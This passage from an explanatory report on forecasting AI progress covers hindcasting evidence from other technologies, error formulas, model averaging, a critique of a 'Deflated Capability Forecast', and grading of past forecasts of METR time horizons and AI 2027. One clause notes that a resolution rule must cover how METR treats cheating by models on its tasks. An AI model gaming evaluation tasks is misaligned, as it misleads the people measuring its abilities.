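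Indexes that combine several tests have a less obvious version of this problem. Analysts usually estimate question difficulty and model ability together, so results from 2026 can change the score of a model from 2024. Refitting the trend at each date does not remove the later results from those scores, so the analyst would also have to rebuild the index using only the results available at that date.

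The simplest precaution is to save a dated copy of the data whenever someone makes a forecast. For older dates, an analyst can at least run the test on both the original and revised measurements and see whether the same curve performs best.

### A walk-forward test of AI progress

Nguyen and Fithian held back results on METR's tasks in their cross-validation, whereas Epoch AI held back later models in its April 2026 comparison of eight curves. Epoch used an expanding window on each of its four series. The first fit used data up to January 2024 for METR's time horizons and up to June 2024 for the ECI, and the window then grew by one model at a time.

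Epoch scored the forecasts over several horizons, from the next model to all models within 12 months. It chose six months as the main horizon in advance, so it could not pick one based on the results. It also prepared each series in four ways, such as keeping only record-setting models or only the main numbered releases from three developers, and its broad conclusions held in all four.

To check how robust each top ranking was, Epoch dropped one model at a time, or one tenth of the daily data at a time, and ranked the curves again. It included a curve in the leading group if that curve beat the original top curve in at least 5% of these versions. Epoch describes this technique as approximate, not a formal test. Several curves did well, so Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate.

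The test is better evidence than an in-sample fit, but it still benefits from hindsight. Nobody in June 2024 could have drawn a separate line for reasoning models, which came out later that year. Epoch also used the enlarged METR suite for every date, and fitted its mathematics index to old and new models together. The test also has little independent data, because only three separate six-month periods fit between June 2024 and the report's publication, and the arrival of reasoning models affected all of them. It therefore cannot show how reliably any of the curves would predict the next change.

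### How trends in other technologies performed

Other technologies have much longer records than AI, and researchers have used those records to test trend forecasts on a large scale. In this method, called *hindcasting*, they pretend to be at a past date and forecast what came next.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, held back later data to compare six formulas for forecasting cost. They used 62 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, chemicals and beer, each with between 10 and 39 years of data on cost and production. For each technology and starting year, they fitted the formulas to the earlier data and forecast the later costs. The formulas included a general form of *Moore's law*, in which cost falls by a steady percentage each year, and *Wright's law*, in which cost falls by a steady percentage each time total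 production doubles.

Wright's law did best, and Moore's law did almost as well. The two are hard to tell apart because production usually grew exponentially, in which case they make nearly the same prediction. Errors also varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. A formula that combined time and production clearly overfitted. It fitted the past well but made such large errors on later data that Nagy and colleagues removed it from the comparison.

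A follow-up study, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), also found that Wright's law predicted only slightly better than Moore's law. The two laws' forecasts were usually wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount, so testing both counts as little more than one trial under the formula for the effective number of trials.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested a random walk with drift on 53 technologies. They made 6,391 forecasts, each using the previous six years of costs (five yearly changes) to predict the cost up to 20 years ahead. Many of the forecasts overlapped, so Farmer and Lafond simulated copies of the whole dataset to find out what errors to expect.

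The errors grew about as the theory predicted as forecasts reached further ahead. Squared errors were roughly twice as large as they would be if each year's surprise were independent, because good years tended to follow good years. Forecasts also improved as the window got longer, up to 16 years, the longest that Farmer and Lafond tested in detail. Beyond 11 years ahead, there was some evidence that progress was slower than forecast.

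This study also used some hindsight. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had not improved significantly over their full records, including nuclear power, whose cost rose. A forecaster at the start of those records could not have known which ones to drop. People who chart AI progress may also use hindsight when they choose to track the abilities that have improved fastest.

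### The size of the forecast error

Farmer and Lafond derived a formula for the error of a random walk with drift. Let $K$ be the standard deviation of the yearly surprises, $m$ the years of data and $\tau$ the number of years ahead. The variance of the forecast error is

$$K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

The first term comes from new surprises, which add $K^2$ to the variance each year. The second comes from error in the estimated growth rate. The estimate has a variance of $K^2/m$, and the forecast multiplies its error by $\tau$, which multiplies the variance by $\tau^2$.

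Suppose $K$ is 0.8 doublings and the forecast is two years ahead. With six years of data, the standard error is $0.8 \times \sqrt{2 + 4/6}$, or 1.3 doublings, which is a factor of about 2.5 in either direction. With two years of data, it is 1.6 doublings, a factor of 3. If horizons double every seven months, an error of 1.3 doublings corresponds to about nine months.

Measuring more models within the same two years would help estimate $K$ but not the growth rate, because in a random walk the estimated growth rate depends only on the first and last values.

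A $K$ of 0.8 is reasonable for time horizons, but far from certain. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies have larger surprises, and fitted this relationship in two ways. For a quantity that doubles every seven months, one fit gives a $K$ of 0.8 doublings and the other gives 1.3. Both fits extrapolate beyond the data, since the fastest-improving technology in the study, DNA sequencing, halved in cost about every ten months. METR's $R^2$ of 0.98 would correspond to a similar $K$ of about 0.7 if the series from GPT-2 to o3 were a random walk with evenly spaced records.

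When the analyst has to estimate $K$ from the same $m$ years, the average squared error rises by a factor of $(m-1)/(m-3)$. With six years, the standard error rises from 1.3 to 1.7 doublings. With three years or fewer, the correction has no finite value, because so few yearly changes can make $K$ look far too small. Correlation between one year's surprise and the next, as in the 53 technologies, would increase the error further.

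### Whether AI belongs with these technologies

Applying these results to AI means assuming that AI belongs to the same group as the technologies studied. Nagy and colleagues make this assumption within their own data, where they treat all the technologies as products of the same kind of process, each with its own rate and noise. They found that information technologies improved faster than others but followed the same general pattern. The hindcasts include technologies whose trends changed abruptly, so the measured errors already reflect some breaks in trend.

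The studies, though, followed the cost of a unit, such as a watt of solar capacity, while a time horizon measures performance on a chosen set of tasks. The closest AI equivalent would be the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score. Measurement error is also probably larger for time horizons. If the latest horizon has a standard error of half a doubling, the forecast error from six years of data rises from 1.3 to about 1.5 doublings. AI may also speed up its own development, and solar panels and chemicals offer little evidence about that.

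The uncertainty in forecasts of other technologies is therefore most useful as a rough minimum for the uncertainty in AI forecasts, since AI has a faster trend and a shorter record and is probably not much easier to forecast. The other technologies are less useful for deciding between a steady trend and an accelerating one, because both studies mainly tested formulas with steady rates.

They also can't show how much AI history to use. Long windows worked best for the 53 technologies, which favours starting the time-horizon trend in 2019 unless the growth rate has changed enough since then. Suppose the rate rose two years ago and has stayed at its new level. With a $K$ of 0.8 and no measurement error, a two-year window forecasts the next two years better than a six-year window if the rise was more than about 0.7 doublings a year. That is a 40% speed-up if the rate was originally one doubling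 every seven months, and it brings the rate to one every five months. Epoch AI's breakpoint estimate for METR's original series was also 40%, which would make the two windows about equally good. The faster growth since 2024 on METR's enlarged suite would favour the shorter window.

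## Widening the interval that is reported

An interval calculated from one fitted line allows for noise in the data, but it takes for granted that the analyst chose the right specification. The simplest remedy is to mix the forecasts of several specifications. If specification $k$ has weight $w_k$, mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$, the variance of the mixture is

$$\sigma^2 = \sum_k w_k\,\sigma_k^2 + \sum_k w_k\,(\mu_k - \bar\mu)^2$$

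where $\bar\mu$ is the weighted mean. The first sum is the average variance within the forecasts, and the second is the variance between them.

Starting from a 12-hour time horizon, the long-run trend reaches one working month after 27 months, and a four-month doubling time reaches it after 15. Weighting the two forecasts equally gives a mean of 21 months. Each forecast is six months from the mean, so the gap between them alone gives a standard deviation of six months. If each forecast also has a standard deviation of five months, the total standard deviation is $\sqrt{25 + 36}$, or 7.8 months. The 95% interval of the mixture runs from about 7 to 35 months, a width of 28 months, compared with 20 for either forecast alone.

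Averaging the ends of the two intervals would not work, because the result would not reflect the disagreement between them. One runs from 5 to 25 months and the other from 17 to 37, so the averaged interval would run from 11 to 31 months, which is still only 20 months wide.

Mixing makes less difference when the separate intervals are already realistic. If each has a standard deviation of nine months, mixing raises the total standard deviation only to 10.8 months. Nine months is roughly the error to expect in a two-year forecast, judging by the record of other technologies.

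A mixture can also include a curve that levels off below the target. If that curve has a weight of 10%, the 95% interval has no latest date, but the forecaster can still report the median and the chance of reaching the target by particular dates.

Giving every specification equal weight can favor one view because it has more variants. In the earlier list of 432 specifications, 288 started in 2024 or later, so counting each one once would give the recent trend two-thirds of the weight. It is better to divide the weight first among a few distinct views and then among the variants of each.

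### Letting the data set the weights

*Bayesian model averaging* weights each specification by its probability given the data $y$:

$$p(M_k \mid y) = \frac{p(y \mid M_k)\,p(M_k)}{\sum_j p(y \mid M_j)\,p(M_j)}$$

Here $p(M_k)$ is the weight the forecaster gave specification $M_k$ beforehand. $p(y \mid M_k)$ is the probability of the data under that specification, averaged over its prior distribution for the coefficients.

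That average makes the weights sensitive to the choice of prior, as *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) explains. Suppose a coefficient is probably between −1 and 1, and its prior is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10. Widening the prior's standard deviation to 100 hardly changes the estimate, but it cuts the probability of the data under that specification about tenfold. If the 15-month forecast came from a steepening curve with such a prior on its curvature, widening the prior would cut the forecast's weight from 50% to 9%. The mean forecast would then move from 21 months to 26, although the fitted curves would hardly change.

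Bayesian averaging has a second weakness when none of the candidate curves is true, which is surely the case for AI trends. As data accumulate, it puts nearly all the weight on the candidate closest to the truth, and the mixture becomes a single curve again.

*Stacking* chooses the weights that make the mixture itself predict best. It uses the leave-one-out probability densities that each specification gives to the missing points. The weights, which are non-negative and add up to 1, maximise

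$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sum_k w_k\, p(y_i \mid y_{-i}, M_k)$$

Suppose curve A gives a density of 0.4 to six of ten missing points and 0.1 to the other four, while curve B does the reverse. The product of A's densities is 16 times the product of B's, so a version of Bayesian averaging that uses these products would give A 94% of the weight. With 100 points in the same proportions, A would get practically all of it. Stacking gives A two-thirds of the weight in both cases, because B predicts some of the points much better.

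Yao and colleagues recommend stacking based on simulations and real data. *A Cheat Sheet for Bayesian Prediction* (2023) reports that stacking can be more robust than Bayesian averaging, possibly because it uses cross-validation. But short series make its weights unstable. In the ten-point example, changing which model better predicts a single point moves A's weight from 67% to either 50% or 83%.

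Neither method can show which extrapolation is right. The weights depend on how well the curves predict points within the observed data. On that measure, the straight and steepening curves fitted to METR's data scored almost the same, even though they predicted dates years apart for a distant target. Scores for held-out task results, like Nguyen and Fithian's, have no bearing on future growth. Walk-forward scores are more relevant, but there are only about seven of them, and the curves barely differ over short forecasts.

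The list of candidates also limits what a mixture can forecast. Yoo (2018), in *Discussion on Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions*, repeats a warning that a weighted mixture cannot reproduce the truth if the truth is not a mixture of the candidates. For instance, no weighting of a straight line and a steepening curve will forecast a plateau.

Yao and colleagues would prefer to build one larger model that contains all the candidates as special cases. A quadratic, for example, already contains the straight line as the case of zero curvature. With so little data, however, the prior on the curvature would largely decide the forecast, just as the weights did. If the forecaster chooses a few clearly different specifications before seeing the dates they give, equal weights are probably as good as any the data can supply.

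### The Deflated Capability Forecast

In *The Validation Crisis*, Saks tries to apply the finance corrections directly to AI forecasts. He turned to those corrections after six or seven of his own trading strategies looked excellent on past prices and then failed proper validation. He saw the same pattern in AI forecasts, whose intervals don't account for the alternatives the forecaster could have tried.

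His *Deflated Capability Forecast* is a rule for widening a published interval. It has five inputs: the published date, its 95% interval, an estimated number of trials, the type of forecast (which determines how to measure its performance) and an allowance for regulation.

Forecasters rarely say how many variants they tried, so Saks estimates a range. The lower limit is the number of variants that the forecaster disclosed. The upper limit is based on citations, publication rates and computing budgets, which roughly indicate how much the wider research community searched. He takes the geometric mean of the two limits because the expected best result grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of variants. For the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, in which Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted AI that can do AI researchers' work by 2027, the limits are 7 and 189, and the estimate is 36.

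The calculation has three stages:

1. **Deflation.** Calculate the deflated Sharpe ratio (DSR), the probability that a result beats the best of many useless trials, and set $d = 1 - \text{DSR}$. If the published interval has midpoint $\hat t$ and half-width $w$, move the midpoint later by $dw$ and multiply the half-width by $1 + d$.
2. **Overfitting.** Estimate the *probability of forecast overfitting* (PFO), an adaptation of the probability of backtest overfitting that takes forecasts in order of publication. Widen the interval further if the PFO is above one half.
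3. **Regulation.** Multiply the half-width by $\varphi$ and move the interval later by $\delta$ years, since regulators may delay the use of a capability that already exists.

With the constants Saks uses, the final interval is

$$\hat t + dw + \delta \;\pm\; \varphi\,w\,(1+d)\,\bigl(1 + \max(0,\ \text{PFO} - \tfrac12)\bigr)$$

He sets $\varphi$ to about 1.2 and $\delta$ to 0.34 years. He gets $\delta$, the delay, by assuming that European rules hold up deployment by two years and multiplying that by Europe's 17% share of the world economy.

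Saks applied the formula to four outside forecasts: Aschenbrenner's, Cotra's 2020 estimate of when transformative AI will arrive, Cotra's 2022 update, and a 2023 model by Tom Davidson. Cotra's 2020 estimate compares training compute with biological processes such as a human lifetime of learning. Davidson's model estimates how long AI will take to go from automating 20% of cognitive tasks to automating all of them.

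| Forecast | Interval used as input | Estimated trials | Widening after stage 1 | Final widening | Final interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | 2025–2029 | 36 | 1.28 | 1.54 | 2024.8–2031.0 |
| Cotra, 2020 | 2031–2100 | 35 | 1.28 | 1.53 | 2022.6–2128.2 |
| Cotra, 2022 | 2030–2100 | 73 | 1.45 | 1.73 | 2020.3–2141.6 |
| Davidson, 2023 | 1–10 years | 222 | 1.69 | 2.02 | −0.2–18.0 years |

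Saks gives no result for METR's time-horizon trend, the most relevant forecast here. METR disclosed about 10,000 variations, far more than the signs of community search suggested, and Saks's rules withhold an estimate in that case. Nearly all of those variations imitated chance differences in the data, so they should not have counted as trials. Epoch AI's compute trend has no result either, because Saks has not yet built the series of errors that the calculation requires.

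### A prediction that could not come true

Before calculating anything, Saks registered a prediction that the first stage would make Aschenbrenner's interval at least 2.3 times as wide. The actual factor was 1.285. Saks reports this as a plain failure and blames his overconfidence, since he had picked 2.3 by intuition. None of the later results reached 2.3, even with the allowance for regulation.

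The formula could not have succeeded, because its first stage multiplies an interval's width by $1 + d$, and $d$ is a probability, so the factor can never exceed 2. Even a forecast with no evidence behind it would get an interval only twice as wide as its author claimed.

Saks regards the failure as the strongest evidence that he applies his discipline to himself. It is good evidence of honest reporting but doesn't help validate the method, because the prediction was about the output of his own formula, and nothing that happens in AI could have changed the result.

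### What the widening depends on

The first stage requires a Sharpe ratio, which is normally calculated from a record of returns, and an AI forecast has none. Saks proposed an equivalent based on how far progress strays from the trend, but he had not built the series needed to calculate it for these forecasts. He assumed a ratio of 2.5 over 12 periods for all four forecasts, the figures from his made-up teaching example. Aschenbrenner's first-stage widening would be 1.61 with a ratio of 2 and 1.12 with a ratio of 3.

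The assumed standard deviation of the trials' ratios is less visible but matters even more. Saks compares 2.5 with 2.15, the expected best of 36 useless trials when that standard deviation is 1. If only luck separated the trials, the standard deviation over 12 periods would be about 0.29, and the expected best would be 0.62. The DSR would then be 0.999, and the first stage would widen the interval by about 0.1% instead of 28%. The book gives the smaller standard deviation when it discusses the theory but uses the larger one in its calculations.

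The number of trials is uncertain too. For Cotra's 2020 forecast, the upper limit on trials is 69 under one way of counting the related literature and about 6,300 under another. The second count would raise the estimated number of trials from 35 to about 340 and the first-stage widening from 1.28 to about 1.76. Under Saks's own rules, a range that wide would not be an acceptable basis for a single figure.

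The overfitting term has no effect on any of the results. Saks has no outcomes from which to estimate the PFO and sets it at about one half, so the term multiplies the interval by exactly 1.

Some of the inputs are not 95% intervals. Aschenbrenner gave no interval, so Saks derived one from the range of growth the essay allows for. Cotra's 2020 range runs from the date with a 10% chance to the date with an 80% chance, and Davidson's runs from 25% to 80%. Treating such a range as a symmetric 95% interval distorts the centre as well as the width. Cotra's 2022 median was 2040, but the formula starts from 2065, the midpoint of the range, and ends at 2081.

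Widening an interval does not correct a centre that selection has shifted. Saks's formula always moves the centre later, whichever direction the search shifted it. Suppose an analyst picks the latest of several dates, 27 months with an interval from 17 to 37, when the true answer is 15. With the same $d$ as for Aschenbrenner, the first stage moves the centre to 30 months and leaves the early end at 17, so the corrected interval still excludes the true answer. Shrinking the growth rate towards a value chosen beforehand can instead move the date in either direction.

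Saks also produces a full probability distribution, which assigns no probability to dates before the start of the original interval. For Cotra's 2020 forecast, that leaves no chance of transformative AI before 2031, although Cotra had given it 10%. The distribution is also narrow at the late end, because beyond the final interval Saks replaces the normal curve with an exponential tail that has an average length of 0.34 years. In the same forecast, the normal tail would have averaged about ten years.

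Saks acknowledges many of these limits. He labels all the results speculative and says that nobody has checked the combined formula against real outcomes. His own tests showed that his method for estimating the variance needed about 20 observations when neighbouring errors had a correlation of 0.3, about 50 at 0.5, and more than 60 at 0.7, but he had only 12 periods. When he applied the formula to one of his own claims about percentages, the interval reached 105.7%, and he published it without trimming it.

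The attempt still has merits. Saks asks forecasters to disclose what they tried, which most don't do, and released the formula and code so that anyone can change an assumption and see how much it matters. The factors of 1.3 to 2 are not usable estimates of how overconfident these forecasts were, but the book's advice on registering forecasts does not depend on them.

### What to fix in advance

Saks argues that publishing a method does not replace committing to a forecast before the data arrive. An author can quietly edit a blog post or decide afterwards what counts as success. Registration produces a *frozen forecast*, which the forecaster leaves unchanged after publication and scores only on later data.

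A forecaster should first specify the data version, because scores change. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares a survey's predictions with results on several benchmarks. For OSWorld, a set of simple computer-use tasks, the median forecast was 60%. The recorded result was 66.3% when the article came out, but Epoch later changed it to 72.6%, which doubled the forecast's error. For time horizons, a forecaster should name the task suite and say how to convert the result if METR changes the suite.

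The specification should include the code, the choices in it and a list of the alternatives the forecaster tried. Saks also recommends publishing a cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from the file that changes if anyone edits the file. Forecasters can still change their minds by starting a new record. Cotra's 2022 update, for example, could have been a second record, while the 2020 forecast stayed in place for scoring.

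A resolution rule states what counts as the outcome and when someone will check it. For a time horizon, the rule has to cover awkward cases such as a measurement of "at least 16 hours", a result that depends on how METR treats cheating, or a leading model that METR never measures. Saks admits his own registration falls short here, because his six conditions for rejecting his claims have no dates.

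The forecaster also needs to state the interval's probability and how the interval will be scored. The simplest check is *interval coverage*, the share of outcomes that fall inside. About 80% of outcomes should fall inside 80% intervals, but checking this takes many forecasts. Even for a calibrated forecaster, there is a 12% chance that six or fewer of ten outcomes fall inside, and forecasts about the same AI models tend to miss together. Coverage also doesn't penalise needlessly wide intervals.

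The *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) takes width into account:

$$\text{CRPS}(F, y) = \int \bigl(F(t) - \mathbf{1}\{t \ge y\}\bigr)^2\,dt$$

$F(t)$ is the forecast probability that the outcome comes no later than $t$, and $y$ is the actual outcome. The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{t \ge y\}$ is 0 before the outcome and 1 from then on. Lower scores are better, and the score for a forecast of a single date is its error in months. Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe, so this is a *proper scoring rule*.

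Under this rule, the 15-month forecast with a standard deviation of five months scores 1.2 if the outcome is 15 months and 9.2 if it is 27. An equal mixture of this forecast and the 27-month forecast scores 3.5 in both cases. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the mixture has the better average score, 3.5 against 5.2. A forecaster with good reason to trust the faster trend should still give it more weight.

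Arrival dates are awkward to score because the forecaster may have to wait years, and any probability assigned to the target never being reached makes the CRPS infinite. Forecasting the logarithm of the time horizon on fixed dates, such as the end of each of the next three years, is more practical. Errors are then measured in doublings, and the first forecast can be scored within a year.

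## Scoring past forecasts of time horizons and benchmark scores

Few people who forecast AI progress in 2025 published a resolution rule or an interval. But several gave a starting level, a growth rate and a date, which is enough to compare their forecasts with later measurements.

### METR's March 2025 trend

When Kwa and colleagues published their trend in March 2025, the best model they had measured was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released the month before, with a horizon of about one hour. Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and apparently about every four months since 2024. Starting from one hour, doubling every seven months gives 3.3 hours after a year, and doubling every four months gives 8 hours. METR's corrected estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, was about 12 hours.

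Opus 4.6 set a record, so ending the comparison there could make the faster rate look more accurate than it is. Other models can be checked on the same tasks, using the enlarged suite that METR introduced in January 2026. On that suite, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes, with a 95% interval from 32 to 106 minutes.

| Model | Seven-month doublings | Four-month doublings | METR's estimate (95% interval) |
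|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 1.8 hours | 2.8 hours | 3.6 hours (2.0–8.0) |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 2.4 hours | 4.8 hours | 5.3 hours (2.8–12.2) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 3.3 hours | 8.0 hours | 12 hours (5.3–66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, measured by May 2026 | 4.4 hours | 13.5 hours | At least 16 hours (8.5–55) |

The seven-month forecast is below all four intervals, and the four-month forecast is inside all four. METR made the first two estimates before its March 2026 correction, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Lowering those two estimates by the full 20% would put the seven-month forecast just inside their intervals, so the evidence against that forecast comes mainly from the 2026 models.

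The four rows are also far from independent tests, because every forecast starts from the same measurement of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If that model's true horizon was 106 minutes, doubling every seven months would give 5.8 hours in February 2026, which is just inside the interval for Opus 4.6. But if the errors in the starting and ending measurements are independent, horizons doubled at least 2.1 times over the year, or at least once every 5.6 months, which still excludes a seven-month doubling time.

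METR's trend line was less accurate than extrapolating from the latest model's time horizon. The line reaches a one-month horizon in late 2029, and tracing it back from there gives only about two hours for February 2026. A forecast that weighted the two growth rates equally would have been about 5 hours, a little over one doubling too low.

These comparisons would be misleading if the forecast and the outcome came from different task suites. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) estimated in August 2025 that horizons had doubled about every 135 days that year. At that rate, METR's original figure for GPT-5, 2 hours 17 minutes, would grow to 5.8 hours in six months, and GPT-5's 3.6 hours on the enlarged suite would grow to 9.1. The first forecast misses Opus 4.6's horizon by a whole doubling and the second by 0.4 of a doubling. Only the second comparison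 is fair, because Opus 4.6 was also measured on the enlarged suite. The software that runs the tests also affects the measured horizon. When METR ran its original tasks on two different systems, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 122 minutes on one and 164 on the other.

The result also depends on the success threshold. At 80% success, METR reported time horizons of 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a little over an hour for Opus 4.6, a doubling time of five to six months. By this measure, the outcome was about midway between the two forecasts. Failures on very easy tasks held down the Opus 4.6 figure, and without them the doubling time would again be about four months.

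The uneven difficulty of METR's tasks doesn't explain why the fast rate continued. The time horizons of models from 2023 and 2024 rose through the range below 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty barely increases with task length. That was a decent reason in March 2025 to expect slower growth above 30 minutes, but growth did not slow.

The latest estimates come from the suite of longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues introduced in November 2026. Citing The Information, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. GPT-6 Astra was in use by September. Extrapolating from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to that month gives 27 hours with four-month doublings and less than 7 hours with seven-month doublings,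 compared with a working week of about 40 hours. The change of suite makes this comparison looser than those in the table, but the reported horizon would have to be 2.6 doublings too high for the slower forecast to be right.

METR's 80% interval for when models would reach a one-month (167-hour) horizon, late 2028 to early 2031, now also looks too late. Starting from 40 hours in September 2026, the horizon would reach 167 hours around the end of 2027 even if it doubled only every seven months.

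### Forecasts for the end of 2026

In late 2025, when GPT-5.1 Codex Max held the record for the longest 50% time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, a METR employee polled colleagues about what the record would be at the end of 2026. Twelve people gave an average probability of 68% that it would pass 16 hours, and ten gave an average of 29% that it would pass 32 hours. These averages imply a median slightly above 20 hours. One reader objected that this was far above trend, and doubling Codex Max's horizon every seven months would indeed give only about 10 hours by then.

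If the horizon is now 40 hours, both events have happened, and the staff's squared errors were 0.10 and 0.50. Their total is slightly worse than the score for answering 50% to each question. This scoring is harsh because both questions depend on the same outcome. The poll also assumed that METR would still report a comparable measure, and staff put the chance of a clear resolution at around 60%. Because the suite has since changed, someone could reasonably call the question ambiguous.

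Cotra made a similar forecast on 14 January 2026. The trend since 2019 implied a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra raised this to a median of 24 hours because growth might have sped up. The 20th and 80th percentiles were about 15 and 40 hours. After Opus 4.6's time horizon was estimated at 12 hours, Cotra thought horizons would probably pass 100 hours by the end of the year. Cotra didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally, but noted that Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time.

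An outcome of 40 hours is at the top of Cotra's January range and well below the revised guess. Going from 40 hours to 100 takes 1.3 doublings, or nearly five months at the latest rate. The revision was therefore probably too high, unless models released since September are well above the trend.

Two other forecasts from 2026 concern the rate of growth. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth of about tenfold a year would slow in 2026 or 2027. A doubling time of 3.6 months is almost exactly tenfold growth a year, so there was no sign of slowing by November, though the forecast has another year to run. In April, Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, calculated that doublings every six to seven months would lead to week-long tasks in 2027 and month-long tasks in 2028, but the week-long tasks arrived earlier than that.

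| Forecast | Published | Rule | Prediction | Interval | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, whole series | March 2025 | Seven-month doublings | 3.3 hours in February 2026 | None for this date | 12 hours |
| METR, recent models | March 2025 | Four-month doublings | 8 hours in February 2026 | None for this date | 12 hours |
| METR staff | Late 2025 | Judgement | Just over 20 hours by end of 2026 | 68% above 16 hours, 29% above 32 | About 40 hours by autumn |
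| Cotra | January 2026 | Trend, adjusted upwards | 24 hours by end of 2026 | 15–40 hours (20th–80th percentile) | About 40 hours by autumn |
| Cotra, revised | March 2026 | Judgement | Over 100 hours by end of 2026 | None | About 40 hours by autumn |
| Lee | April 2026 | Six- to seven-month doublings | Week-long tasks in 2027 | None | Autumn 2026 |

Another kind of forecast uses other benchmarks to predict a horizon that METR has not yet measured. In February 2026 a forum author added four benchmarks to the ECI and related the scores of eight models to their METR horizons to estimate the horizons of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex. The estimate for Opus was well ahead, mainly because of its score on one set of visual puzzles. Google then released Gemini 3.1 Pro with many benchmark scores, including a very high one on the same puzzles. Refitting with Gemini included lowered the estimated difficulty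 of the puzzles, and GPT-5.3 Codex moved slightly ahead of Opus although neither model had a new score.

The author's followers had guessed an average time horizon of 7.9 hours for Opus 4.6, and the author had settled on 8.7 hours before the refit. Both guesses were too low by about half a doubling, which is well within METR's margin of error.

### Older forecasts of benchmark scores

In August 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of four benchmarks. *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022), by Steinhardt, compares the median forecasts for June 2022 with the results:

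| Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something-Something V2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 robustness (images altered to mislead the model) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The best MATH score was about 7% when the forecasters started, and they did not expect 50% until 2025. Models reached 50% sooner. People still cite this miss as proof that forecasters underestimate AI, but they rarely mention that the robustness forecast was too high.

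The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) asked about a wider range of outcomes. According to Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, 169 people took part, including 80 superforecasters, who had strong records in earlier tournaments. Participants discussed their reasoning in teams over four months and made their last updates on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

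The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, scored the first results in 2025. Four AI questions had resolved by then: scores on MATH, MMLU and the reading test QuALITY, and whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and AI experts 24.6%.

Closer agreement among the forecasters did not mean greater accuracy. Hadshar reports that the spread of superforecasters' estimates for the date of "advanced AI" shrank by 38% during the tournament, while the spread of AI experts' estimates grew by 35%. The question defined advanced AI by tests such as a two-hour conversation with a judge trying to expose the machine. The superforecasters' median was 2060, with a 90% interval from 2035 to 2120. That question is still open, but the superforecasters did worse than the AI experts on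 the four questions that have resolved.

*How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (Owen, 2024) tested extrapolation more systematically. Owen fitted curves relating scores to training compute and used them to predict the scores of models trained with ten times as much compute. The average error was 6 percentage points for the combined score on a collection of hard tasks, but 18 points for individual tasks. Errors on different tasks partly cancel when the scores are averaged. The test was easier than real forecasting because Owen knew how much compute the later models had used.

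### Grading AI 2027

The *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, is easier to grade than most because it gives numbers for particular months. Readers began grading it that summer, when tdo (2025) posted GPT-5's time horizons in *tdko's Shortform* and commenters compared them with the scenario. One commenter pointed out that the scenario predicted a top score of 85% by the end of August on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software fixes, but the actual top score was about 75%. The top score had been about 64% when the scenario came out, so it had risen about 11 points instead of the predicted 21.

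Another commenter noted that the project's chart had a superexponential curve reaching an 80% horizon of 4 hours at the end of 2025, whereas GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes. In February 2026, Opus 4.6 was a little above one hour, almost two doublings below the chart. But the timelines model published with the scenario, at its default settings, produces a curve that starts at 15 minutes in February 2025 and reaches about 1.3 hours by the end of the year, close to what METR measured. A grader who could choose between the two curves after seeing the results could report either a bad miss or a success.

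*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026 by the scenario's own authors, found that progress in 2025 on the quantitative measures went at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which left the world about three months behind the scenario by the end of the year. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. Self-grading can be lenient, but this grade was against the authors' interest, and the SWE-bench result is consistent with it.

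By November 2026 the grades disagreed much more:

- **Ahead of schedule:** Mowshowitz describes the speed-up that METR found at Anthropic as several months ahead of *AI 2027*.
- **Far too optimistic:** Naam calculates that the scenario's 80% horizons are 111 times as long as those on OpenAI's internal work and 114 times as long as Google's.

Both grades can be right because one concerns the pace of AI research at a single company and the other concerns how reliably models complete everyday work. Each has a weakness. For example, Anthropic's redactions make METR's assessment hard to check.

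Naam's comparisons depend on which time horizon represents the frontier. One of them converts ECI scores into an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for 1 September. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure, which must therefore be about 12 minutes. If the 50% horizon that month was about 40 hours, and 80% horizons are still four to six times shorter, the frontier's 80% horizon was closer to 8 hours, and the conversion may be about three times too high. Even with that correction, the horizon on test tasks would be about 40 times the horizon on OpenAI's own work, and no error in fitting the trend could produce that gap.

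### Whether the ECI kept to its trend

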